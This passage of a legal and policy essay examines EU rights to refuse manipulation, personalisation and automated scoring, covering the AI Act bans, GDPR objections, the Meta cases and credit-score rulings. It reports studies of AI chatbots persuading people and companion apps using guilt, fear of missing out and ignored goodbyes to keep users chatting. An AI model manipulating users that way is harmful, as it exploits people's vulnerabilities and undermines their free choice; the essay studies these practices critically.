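The right to be excluded assumes that people can decide to refuse manipulation, which they can do only if they know about it. If a news app saves alarming headlines for the hour when a reader is tired, and she does not know this, she will not think to refuse them. If she did know, she would be unlikely to agree to them. An opt-out would therefore protect very few people, and an opt-in would amount to a ban because almost nobody would sign up.

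The exception is someone who wants to be influenced, such as a person trying to drink less who might install an app that nags her, tracks her drinking and appeals to her pride. Cohen regards such an app as persuasive rather than manipulative because the user shares its goal and knows how it works. He would still require her express consent to each technique, and would forbid the company to use what it learns about her weaknesses for anything else.

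Better information helps only a little. Susser and colleagues argue that telling someone she is a target does not neutralise the influence, because she would also need to know who is behind it, what they are doing and why. A notice that explained all this would be too long for most people to read. Cohen adds that people who hand over their data cannot foresee how a company will later use it. Sharing very little does not guarantee protection either, because software can infer things about a person from other people's data.

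All this favours a ban, which protects people who never notice the manipulation and puts the burden on the company, which knows what it is doing. A ban can also deal with harm that individual refusals cannot prevent. If a campaign manipulates a hundred thousand voters, a voter who opted out still lives under the government the others elected. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought manipulation interferes with autonomy in much the same way as coercion, and that the same conditions should apply to both. That also supports a ban, since people are not expected to opt out of forms of coercion such as blackmail.

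The difficulty with a ban is its scope. Sunstein thinks manipulation as such is exceptionally hard to regulate in a society that values free markets and free expression. Few people would want to prohibit an advertisement that shows a glamorous couple stepping out of a car, even though it offers no reason to buy the car. Under a broad ban, officials would end up deciding which emotions a politician may appeal to. The harm is also in some doubt. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs empirical evidence for it. This does not rule out a ban, but it suggests that lawmakers should have evidence about the particular techniques they prohibit.

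With a right to refuse, nobody has to decide whether the news reader's headlines meet a definition of manipulation, and another reader could keep an app that responds to her mood. But people can use this right only against something they can identify.

A middle course is to let people refuse personalisation, meaning the use of information about them to decide what they see or hear. They would only have to decide whether an app may adapt to them, without needing to detect manipulation. An auditor could check whether the app still uses their data, which is easier than judging whether a headline exploits them.

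*Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) explains why personalisation might matter. A cafeteria owner who puts the salad in front of the dessert steers every customer in the same way. Software can in effect rearrange the cafeteria for each customer, and keep rearranging it as it learns what works on her. Cohen would legally restrict the use of AI to change someone's behaviour by exploiting weaknesses inferred from her profile, but would leave general design choices alone. A customer who used a right to refuse personalisation would get the same cafeteria as everyone else, although the owner could still put the salad first.

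### How much personal details add

The middle course is worth most if personalisation makes influence much stronger, and the experiments disagree about this.

The best-known result in its favour comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people in the United States debate a topic online with either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than when they debated a human who lacked them.

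People often misread the 81.2 per cent figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the gain from personalisation, but the figure compares GPT-4 with personal details to humans without them. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance. The details may have helped, but the experiment does not show that they account for the whole 81.2 per cent. The figure also does not mean that GPT-4 changed 81 per cent more minds. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) gives the same result more clearly, saying that GPT-4 with personal details out-persuaded a human in roughly two-thirds of trials.

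Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Training a model to persuade had a much bigger effect, as did instructing it to fill its answers with facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A person who refused personalisation would still receive those inaccurate claims.

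The two results are more compatible than they look. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal details, which isolates the effect of those details, while the main figure from Salvi and colleagues compares a model with a human. The Salvi study was also smaller, and its estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 26 to 161 per cent. A model that already has strong arguments for everybody gains little from personal details such as someone's age.

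Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, probably because the messages fitted their recipients better in that study. In both studies, messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Evidence was scarce until recently. The review for *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly tested personalisation.

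Most of these experiments used stable facts about people, such as age and politics. Manipulation, as Susser and colleagues define it, depends more on finding a moment when someone is vulnerable. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly. When the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without. Across all conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

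After the researchers told people about the sensing, its effect on the ratings shrank to a third of a point, which could have been chance. But its effect on opinions did not clearly shrink, so people who know about such a technique may rate it lower and still be influenced by it. This is only tentative evidence, because the disclosure always came halfway through and participants may just have tired of the chatbot.

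The study also has a weakness that matters for a right to refuse. When the chatbot received the body data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and the researchers removed both together. The instructions alone may have made the chatbot more persuasive, for instance by causing it to ask fewer questions, as it did when it had both. With so few participants, the study is little more than a reason to investigate further. Still, Wei and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that services should offer a mode that really does not sense the user.

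Manipulation does not require personal details. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to sway some participants on public policy, investments or food supplements, while a control group read cards slanted in the same way. All versions of the model had the same hidden goal, but only some were instructed to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

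In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model that was not. Both models persuaded people better than the cards on most measures, but the more manipulative one was not significantly more persuasive than the other. On investments and supplements, the instructions to manipulate did help on some measures. A regulator therefore cannot estimate the damage by counting manipulative phrases. The researchers still treat each attempt as a harm in itself, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide.

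Companion chatbots provide the clearest evidence that manipulation works without a profile. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as inducing guilt, hinting that the user was about to miss something, or ignoring the goodbye. The researchers then tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The strongest increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app, so companies have some commercial reason to avoid using them.

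A right to refuse personalisation would not stop these farewells, because a chatbot can use the same plea on everyone. It would probably also make little difference to the average political conversation. It looks most useful against systems that react to a person's mood or tiredness, which have the greatest potential for exploitation, although the evidence about them is the weakest. But the case for the right does not depend entirely on that evidence, because the news reader may not want a company to study her in order to influence her, even if the company is bad at it.

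### The bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU bans the worst cases. Article 5 of the AI Act contains two prohibitions on manipulation, which have applied since 2 February 2025 (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. These guidelines advise companies and regulators, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A regulator has to establish every element of a prohibition, so a practice that lacks one is not banned.

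Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, as well as purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban extends to systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats it as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". This matters for software that develops its tactics by trial and error. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, also includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, which could cover the pleading chatbot.

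The technique must also materially distort behaviour, or aim to. This means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It is almost impossible to prove what one user would otherwise have done. But a company that has compared several farewells on thousands of users will have good evidence in its records, and a regulator should ask for those records.

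Finally, the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. The European Commission tells regulators to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Harm can build up over time. Months of lost sleep or a deepening emotional dependence on a chatbot might be enough, but spending an extra quarter of an hour with it would not be.

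Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems, whatever technique they use, that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. An obvious example would be a lender that used AI to push ruinous loans on people who were already deep in debt. A companion app that pleads with a fourteen-year-old exploits a vulnerability due to age. The provision is harder to apply to a lonely forty-year-old, because it does not list loneliness as a source of vulnerability.

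The news reader would probably lose under either provision. The timing of her headlines may be manipulative, but a bad evening does not count as significant harm. The European Commission also accepts that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative. As Akbulut and colleagues observe, the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, so it does not cover most harm to how people make decisions.

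Cohen criticised the ban that the Commission proposed in 2021. It covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups defined by age or disability, and only where these caused or were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Cohen argued that no firm line separates a subliminal message from one that a person merely fails to notice, since people differ in what they perceive and everyone perceives less when tired. A regulator who took the average person as the standard would ignore the individual differences that machine learning is good at finding. Cohen similarly objected to the list of vulnerable groups, because software can find moments when anyone is vulnerable. Cohen also worried about the harm requirement, because harm would be hard to trace to an opaque system, and a manipulated election may damage democracy without injuring any particular voter.

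Lawmakers dealt with some of this in the final text. They added manipulative and deceptive techniques, so a regulator no longer has to prove that a message was imperceptible. They also added social and economic situations to the list of vulnerabilities and removed the restriction to physical and psychological harm. But they still limited vulnerabilities to a list, and they required the harm to be significant. It remains unclear whether a distorted vote would count as significant harm.

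No one has tested the wording in practice either, as far as public reports show. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules came in October 2026 and concerned incidents at AI laboratories. Regulators do not appear to have announced a case under either manipulation ban. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

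Since 2 December 2026, an addition to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The rule on intimate images allows for consent because some adults might agree to such an image. The manipulation bans have no general exception for consent, although a recital excludes lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent. The lack of a general exception is consistent with the view that hardly anyone would knowingly agree to manipulation.

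The addition is also a useful model for practices that a general ban handles badly. Lawmakers could require companion chatbots to let users leave the first time they say goodbye. A regulator could check this in an afternoon, without proving significant harm or settling what manipulation is. Bans seem right for tactics that lawmakers can describe this precisely, and for anything that does serious damage. For the rest, a right to refuse personalisation is better, because people reasonably differ in how much they want a service to adapt to them.

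The Commission made a similar division in 2021. In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, it left other manipulation of adults to existing laws, which it said guarantee a "free choice not to be subject to profiling". Cohen found this too optimistic because few people have the time to read privacy notices and adjust the settings on every service they use. A right to refuse personalisation would therefore need a simple switch, and the service would have to keep working with personalisation turned off.

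## Refusing profiling that selects content, advertising and offers

People in the EU already have several legal tools for refusing personalisation, but no way to refuse it across every service at once. Someone who wants to refuse has to find out what a company does with her data, identify the legal ground it relies on, choose the tool that fits, send the demand and check that it worked. A company must always stop using her data for direct marketing if she objects, but it can sometimes reject an objection to how it selects the headlines she sees.

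### Finding out what happens, and on what ground

The GDPR requires companies to tell people why they use their data and on what legal ground, usually in a privacy notice. If the notice is vague, the news reader can make an access request, and the company must normally send her a copy of her data within a month. Other EU rules require online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and online shops to tell buyers when software has personalised a price.

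These rules mostly help people who already suspect they are being profiled. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner in the UK, had an unusually clear reason to suspect it because, according to Computer Weekly, Facebook was showing her advertisements about babies and motherhood before she had told her family and friends she was pregnant.

The legal ground determines what she can do next. Facebook's owner, Meta, relied on three grounds for personalised advertising in 2023. It first argued that the advertisements were part of its contract with users, but the Irish data protection regulator rejected this in January and fined Meta €390 million. In April it switched to "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. By November it was asking users for consent. The advertisements looked much the same throughout, but users could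 object only under legitimate interests and withdraw consent only under the third ground.

| Ground or purpose | What the person can do | When the organisation may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Withdraw it at any time | Only if another legal ground really applies |
| Legitimate interests or a public task | Object, for reasons relating to her situation | If it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims |
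| Direct marketing | Object, without giving reasons | Never |
| Contract | Argue that the contract does not require profiling | If the profiling really is necessary |
| Feed on a very large platform | Choose the version without profiling | Until she chooses it |

The news reader's case is hardest to argue when the company relies on a contract, but she still has one. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving Meta that personalised content may be useful to people on a social network without being necessary to provide the network. She could argue that personalised content is likewise not necessary to provide her news app.

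### Sending the refusal

Withdrawing consent should be the simplest way to refuse profiling. Under the GDPR, it must be as easy as giving consent, so a company that let people consent with one tap cannot require a letter to withdraw. Withdrawal stops future use of the data but does not make past use unlawful.

If the app relies on legitimate interests, she can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. She has to give reasons relating to her own situation, such as that she is recovering from an illness and the app keeps choosing stories about it. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. It is unclear how strong her reasons must be. A company could plausibly tell someone who just dislikes profiling that her situation is no different from anyone else's, whereas under the right to be excluded she would not need a reason.

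Her message should name the account and the use she objects to. She should also ask the company to restrict its use of her data while it considers the objection and to erase the profile afterwards. Without the restriction, the profiling may continue for weeks. The company normally has a month to answer, or three for complex requests. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

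The right to object in Convention 108+ is broader than the one in Article 21 because it isn't limited to particular legal grounds. But an organisation can defeat an objection more easily, because its overriding grounds don't have to be "compelling". The treaty's explanatory report interprets the right as unconditional for marketing. The treaty needs 38 ratifications to take effect and still didn't have them in 2025, so in practice people use the right through national laws that follow the treaty's wording.

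An objection to profiling applies only to the organisation that receives it. *Profiling and Convention 108+* (Frenay and Poullet, 2019), a report for the committee that oversees the treaty, explains that profiling usually involves several organisations. One company may collect the data, another train the model and a third use the results. A free news site can have dozens of advertising partners, and few people will write to all of them.

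### Advertising and O'Carroll v Meta

Because the right to refuse direct marketing is absolute, companies have a strong reason to dispute what counts as direct marketing. O'Carroll objected to Facebook's use of her data for targeted advertising, and sued Meta when it did not stop. UK law defines direct marketing as advertising "directed to particular individuals". Inforrm's *Law and media round up 24 March 2025* (2025) reports that Meta replied that it targeted groups of at least 100 users, not individuals.

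This defence is weak because Meta has to assess each user separately to decide who belongs in a group of expectant mothers, and the right covers profiling for marketing as well as the advertisement itself. If the right depended on group size, any advertiser could avoid it by choosing a slightly larger audience.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), intervened on O'Carroll's side. In its summary, *O'Carroll v Meta*, the ICO argues that Meta was using her data for direct marketing and that her right to object was therefore absolute. It offered this view to help the court and made no formal finding that Meta had broken the law.

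The court never ruled, because the parties settled just before the trial in March 2025. Under the agreed statement, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *O'Carroll v Meta* reproduces, Meta will not show O'Carroll direct marketing advertisements on Facebook or profile her for that purpose. Her lawyer told the Law Gazette that the settlement set no legal precedent, although some press coverage called it one, and that Meta still denies that the right covers its advertising. Other users can send the same objection and, if Meta refuses, complain to the regulator, the ICO. Its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025) says that organisations must give users a clear way to opt out.

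### The feed and Bits of Freedom v Meta

The largest services must offer feeds without profiling, so people do not need to object. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems (the software that selects and ranks what people see) must have at least one version that does not use profiling, such as a feed in date order. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to switch versions easily from the place where they see the content. Article 38 does not cover the news reader's app, which is too small and mainly publishes its own articles.

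Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, thought Meta had made its feed without profiling hard to find and even harder to keep. Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, and it later asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The feed was behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to their messages, according to *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone closed them.

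On 2 October 2025 the court ruled that this broke Articles 27(3) and 38. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that a person who actively chooses a feed without profiling does not reverse that choice by visiting another part of the app. Making her choose again at every visit wears her down, which the judges also considered contrary to the Act's ban on deceptive design. They ordered Meta to preserve the choice and make it directly accessible in several places where it was not. Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months, but also that any order should end with the Dutch elections at the end of October. Fabbri points out that if both arguments had succeeded, Meta would never have had to comply.

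Another judgment gave Meta until the end of the year, and it made the changes on 6 January 2026. At the appeal hearing that month, Meta mainly disputed whether the matter was urgent. It had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, and said it would raise them later in full proceedings. In March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld both orders. It also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, because the first cap was too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's size. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta could reach the new cap in 100 days.

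Bits of Freedom won only part of its case. The appeal judges accepted that users understand a small downward arrow as a menu. They did not consider the missing functions, because the organisation had not attached a claim to that complaint. It therefore remains open whether a platform may offer a poorer service to people who refuse profiling, and future claimants should raise the question explicitly.

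Checking Meta's compliance took months. Bits of Freedom's Dutch post *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) describes how the organisation repeatedly tested the apps with help from users and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in phases and often showed different groups different designs, so the testers could not tell whether an old menu was a bug, an experiment or a breach. At least 4 per cent of users still had the old version two months after many others had the new one. By August 2026 Meta appeared to comply fully.

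The news reader can do this only in a limited way, by comparing her front page with a friend's and making another access request a few months later to see whether her profile is still growing. A regulator that can inspect the system itself could give her a much more reliable answer.

Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will decide whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only Dutch users. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the main enforcer of these rules for very large platforms, has not explained what an accessible choice should look like. Fabbri thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could influence practice across the EU.

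### Paying to avoid tracking

In November 2023 Meta gave its users in the EU a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying at least €9.99 a month for a service without advertisements. Meta relied on a remark in the Court of Justice's July ruling that people who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

The case for this model is that running a social network costs money, which personalised advertising brings in, and that people who refuse the advertising could reasonably pay a fee instead, as newspaper subscribers do. The objection is that consent must be freely given, and a person whose friends and clubs are all on Facebook cannot easily go elsewhere. The fee is also hardest on people with little money. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb reports that about 99.9 per cent of people agree to tracking when a website charges a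 small fee to avoid it, although only 3 to 10 per cent say they want personalised advertising.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU data protection regulators, advised in April 2024 that large platforms will usually fail to obtain valid consent if users can only consent to tracking for personalised advertising or pay. It suggested adding a free version with less intrusive advertising, such as advertisements matched to the page instead of the reader. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful digital companies, for offering only those two options from March to November 2024. Meta announced that it would appeal. It had already introduced a free option with less personalised advertising in November 2024, and in December 2025 it agreed with the Commission to give users a clearer choice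 from January 2026.

In the UK, by contrast, Meta announced a subscription from £2.99 a month after the O'Carroll settlement, and the ICO welcomed it. O'Carroll had asked Meta to stop targeting her, not to sell her an ad-free version. Most people who want what she obtained will now probably have to pay for it.

The free third option seems best for services that people can hardly avoid. A small newspaper has a better case for charging, because its readers have other sources of news and it has fewer ways to make money.

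### How defaults and menus decide the result

Fabbri asks whether people will use the control that Bits of Freedom won. There is little public data on how often people switch to feeds without profiling, and in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for outside experts to study this. The evidence from advertising is better, and it suggests that the design of the choice matters greatly.

Americans can opt out of much targeted advertising through AdChoices, an industry scheme reached through a small icon on advertisements. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that only 0.23 per cent of American advertising views came from people who had opted out. From April 2021, Apple required iPhone apps to ask users for permission to track them. The analytics firm Flurry found that roughly a quarter of users agreed, while AppsFlyer, which counted only people who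 had seen the request, put the figure at nearly half. People refused far more often when apps asked them directly than when they had to find the opt-out themselves.

Small details in the design of consent notices also affect how many people agree to tracking. Christine Utz and colleagues tested notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website in 2019. They concluded that fewer than 0.1 per cent would agree to tracking by other companies if sites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately. In a 2020 experiment, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page of a notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, an increase surely too large to be explained by a change in people's views on privacy.

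Companies that cite few opt-outs and campaigners who cite few opt-ins have therefore not shown whether people like or hate profiling, because many users simply want to get to the page.

Regulators can act against the crudest designs that discourage refusal. In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites let people accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them.

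### One signal for every website

Global Privacy Control, a browser setting, can spare people some of this work. It adds a short signal to every request the browser sends to a website, an instruction not to sell or share the person's data. People switch it on once, and the browser then sends the signal even to sites they have never visited before.

Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, failed because most websites ignored it. Global Privacy Control has done better because California treats it as a legally valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state claims, including that it had ignored the signal. From 1 January 2027 California will require browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

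European law is less clear. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object by automated means, and in 2023 a Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn for telling users that it ignored Do Not Track, reasoning that such a signal can be a valid objection. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring websites to respect choices sent by browsers, but exempting media companies, which depend on advertising. In *A Rights-Based Digital Fairness Act*, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2025) also want legal support for consent signals from browsers.

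Even if every site obeyed the opt-out signal, the news reader's front page could still be personalised. The Californian opt-out covers the sale of data and its sharing for advertising across different services. It does not stop her app from arranging headlines based on what she reads there. For that, she would need a signal that also opts her out of personalisation by the service she is using.

### What people lose by refusing

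Personalisation helps people find things in collections too large to browse, and helps small businesses reach the few customers who might want an unusual product. It also pays for free services. Johnson and colleagues found that advertisements shown to people who had opted out earned 52 per cent less than comparable ones shown to other users. If refusals became common, publishers would have to replace the lost revenue.

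Andrew Guess and colleagues moved thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds ordered by date instead of by profiling for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change detectably. These results weaken the claim that refusing profiling improves what people read, but not the claim that people should be able to choose.

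Offers are harder to assess, because the same profile can help or hurt a customer. Frenay and Poullet mention models that predict which customers are about to leave for a competitor. A phone company could use one to offer those customers a discount and to keep prices high for people it expects to stay. Someone who refuses profiling does not know which group she was in, so she cannot tell whether refusing saved or lost her money.

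Opt-outs may also strengthen the companies that worry people most. A large platform has millions of logged-in users and can learn a lot from their activity on its own services, while a small publisher depends on outside firms that follow readers from site to site. People may also be more willing to consent to tracking by a company they know. Johnson, Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology firms for their EU visitors shortly after the GDPR took effect, while concentration among those firms rose by 17 per cent, to Google's advantage. The number of firms that websites used recovered within months, so this is better evidence of a short-term effect than a lasting one. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over its tracking prompt, partly because the way Apple applied it harmed smaller publishers.

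This is an argument against rules that restrict only data sharing between companies. Article 38 applies to what a very large platform learns from its own users and exempts small competitors, so if anything it should have the opposite effect.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions. If they adopt it as proposed, it will apply twelve months after it enters into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

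The Digital Fairness Act's rules on deceptive design would help people who refuse profiling. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and exempts practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new ban would apply to any trader with an online interface, including the news app. Ten practices would be illegal in all circumstances, including needlessly complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Article 29 would also ban any conduct or design that undermines the Act's digital rules, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing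 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

The proposal is more cautious on personalisation. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable people, again only if the trader knows that they are minors or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. This avoids extra surveillance, but it would let a company defend itself by saying it did not know. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one.

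These articles also do not give adults a general right to refuse personalisation. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat had proposed a right to a non-personalised version of any service that does not technically need personalisation. That right would give the news reader roughly what she wants without an argument about legal grounds.

Article 17 would mostly require companies to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves users to turn the features off. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Since these respondents already wanted new rules, the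 figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants. The evidence on defaults supports her better, because it suggests that very few people will ever find the switch. Lawmakers who don't want to choose the default could require services to ask each user once, with two equally prominent buttons, and remember the answer.

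## Refusing predictions and scores that lead to decisions

Someone who refuses a credit score may lose the loan, while turning off a profiled news feed loses her some convenient headlines at most, so with the score it matters more what she is refusing. She may not want anyone to score her at all. She may accept the score but not want a particular bank to rely on it. Or she may accept both and only want a human to make the decision. The right to be excluded, as the Council of Europe committee worded it in 2020, covers the scoring itself, because it mentions predictions without requiring any decision. Most existing laws help only the person who wants a human to decide.

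Suppose a woman applies online for €5,000 to replace her boiler. The bank's software requests a score from a credit agency and refuses her within a minute.

Credit agencies in the EU usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for scoring, so she can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. The agency will probably answer that lenders need reliable information about everyone who applies, and that this overrides her objection. She has a better chance of removing particular facts from her score. When people were released from their debts after insolvency, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, used to keep the record for three years, although the public register deleted it after six months. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a private agency may not keep such records for longer than the register does. Erasing one may improve her score, but it won't stop the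 agency from scoring her.

She cannot easily stop the bank from assessing her either, because EU law requires lenders to check whether a consumer can repay. At most she could ask for a check by other means, such as payslips and bank statements. Even a legal right to this might not help her much, because applicants with good scores benefit from showing them, so a lender may assume that anyone who refuses has a bad one. Lawmakers would have to forbid lenders to penalise her for refusing, and someone would have to pay for the slower checks.

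### Is there a decision?

Her remaining option is to demand a human decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people a right "not to be subject to" decisions that software makes alone, for example by profiling them, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) traces the idea to earlier French data protection law and the EU's 1995 directive.

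The bank's refusal is plainly a decision, but it is less clear whether the agency, which only supplied a number, has made one too. The Court of Justice answered this in another SCHUFA case, also in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. The regulator in the state of Hesse took no further action, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA.

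The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. It was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender were treated as taking a decision. The borrower would then have to ask the lender for an explanation, even though only SCHUFA knows how it calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to her under Article 22.

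The ruling also settled an old dispute about the wording. Some lawyers had read "the right not to be subject to" as something a person must invoke, like an objection. The Court treated it as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains. The drafters who discussed the right to be excluded in 2021 left the same ambiguity unresolved in their text.

The judgment covers credit scores only where the lender relies heavily on them, and the Court did not say how heavily. A bank that gives the score a third of the weight, alongside income and existing debts, could argue that it does not "draw strongly" on the score. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. Our borrower would find this hard to check, because only the bank knows how often it lends to people with low scores. A regulator could ask for those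 figures.

### Is it solely automated?

In her case the answer is yes, because no employee saw the application. Many banks work differently. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer. The study calls this a partly automated decision and points out that it carries many of the same risks as a fully automated one, because people may simply follow the computer's advice. Token approval by an employee does not take a decision outside Article 22, although it can be hard to prove that the approval was only a token.

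Software can also cause most of the harm before an employee becomes involved. A lender might let it approve the best applicants, reject the worst and pass the rest to staff, so that applicants to the same lender have different rights. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, agrees with an article's argument that "upstream" automation in such multi-stage decisions can seriously affect people's rights without coming under Article 22.

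The SCHUFA ruling closes part of this gap. If an employee signs the refusal but relies heavily on the agency's score, the borrower can still bring a claim against the agency. It is less clear what happens when the bank calculates the score itself and an employee then decides. The borrower can get her explanation from the bank, so the Court's concern about a gap in protection applies less. A court could still extend the ruling to these cases, since the score affects her in the same way whoever calculates it.

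### Is the effect serious enough?

A refused loan passes this test easily, because a recital to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The sum can be small. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, discussed below, the customer wanted a phone contract costing €10 a month.

A score with no consequences fails the test, even if being scored is unpleasant. The news reader's front page usually fails it too. Approval at a higher interest rate is a borderline case. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a €5,000 loan adds about €12 in the first year, which a court would probably not consider significant. But a rate that made the loan unaffordable would amount to a refusal.

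### Does an exception apply?

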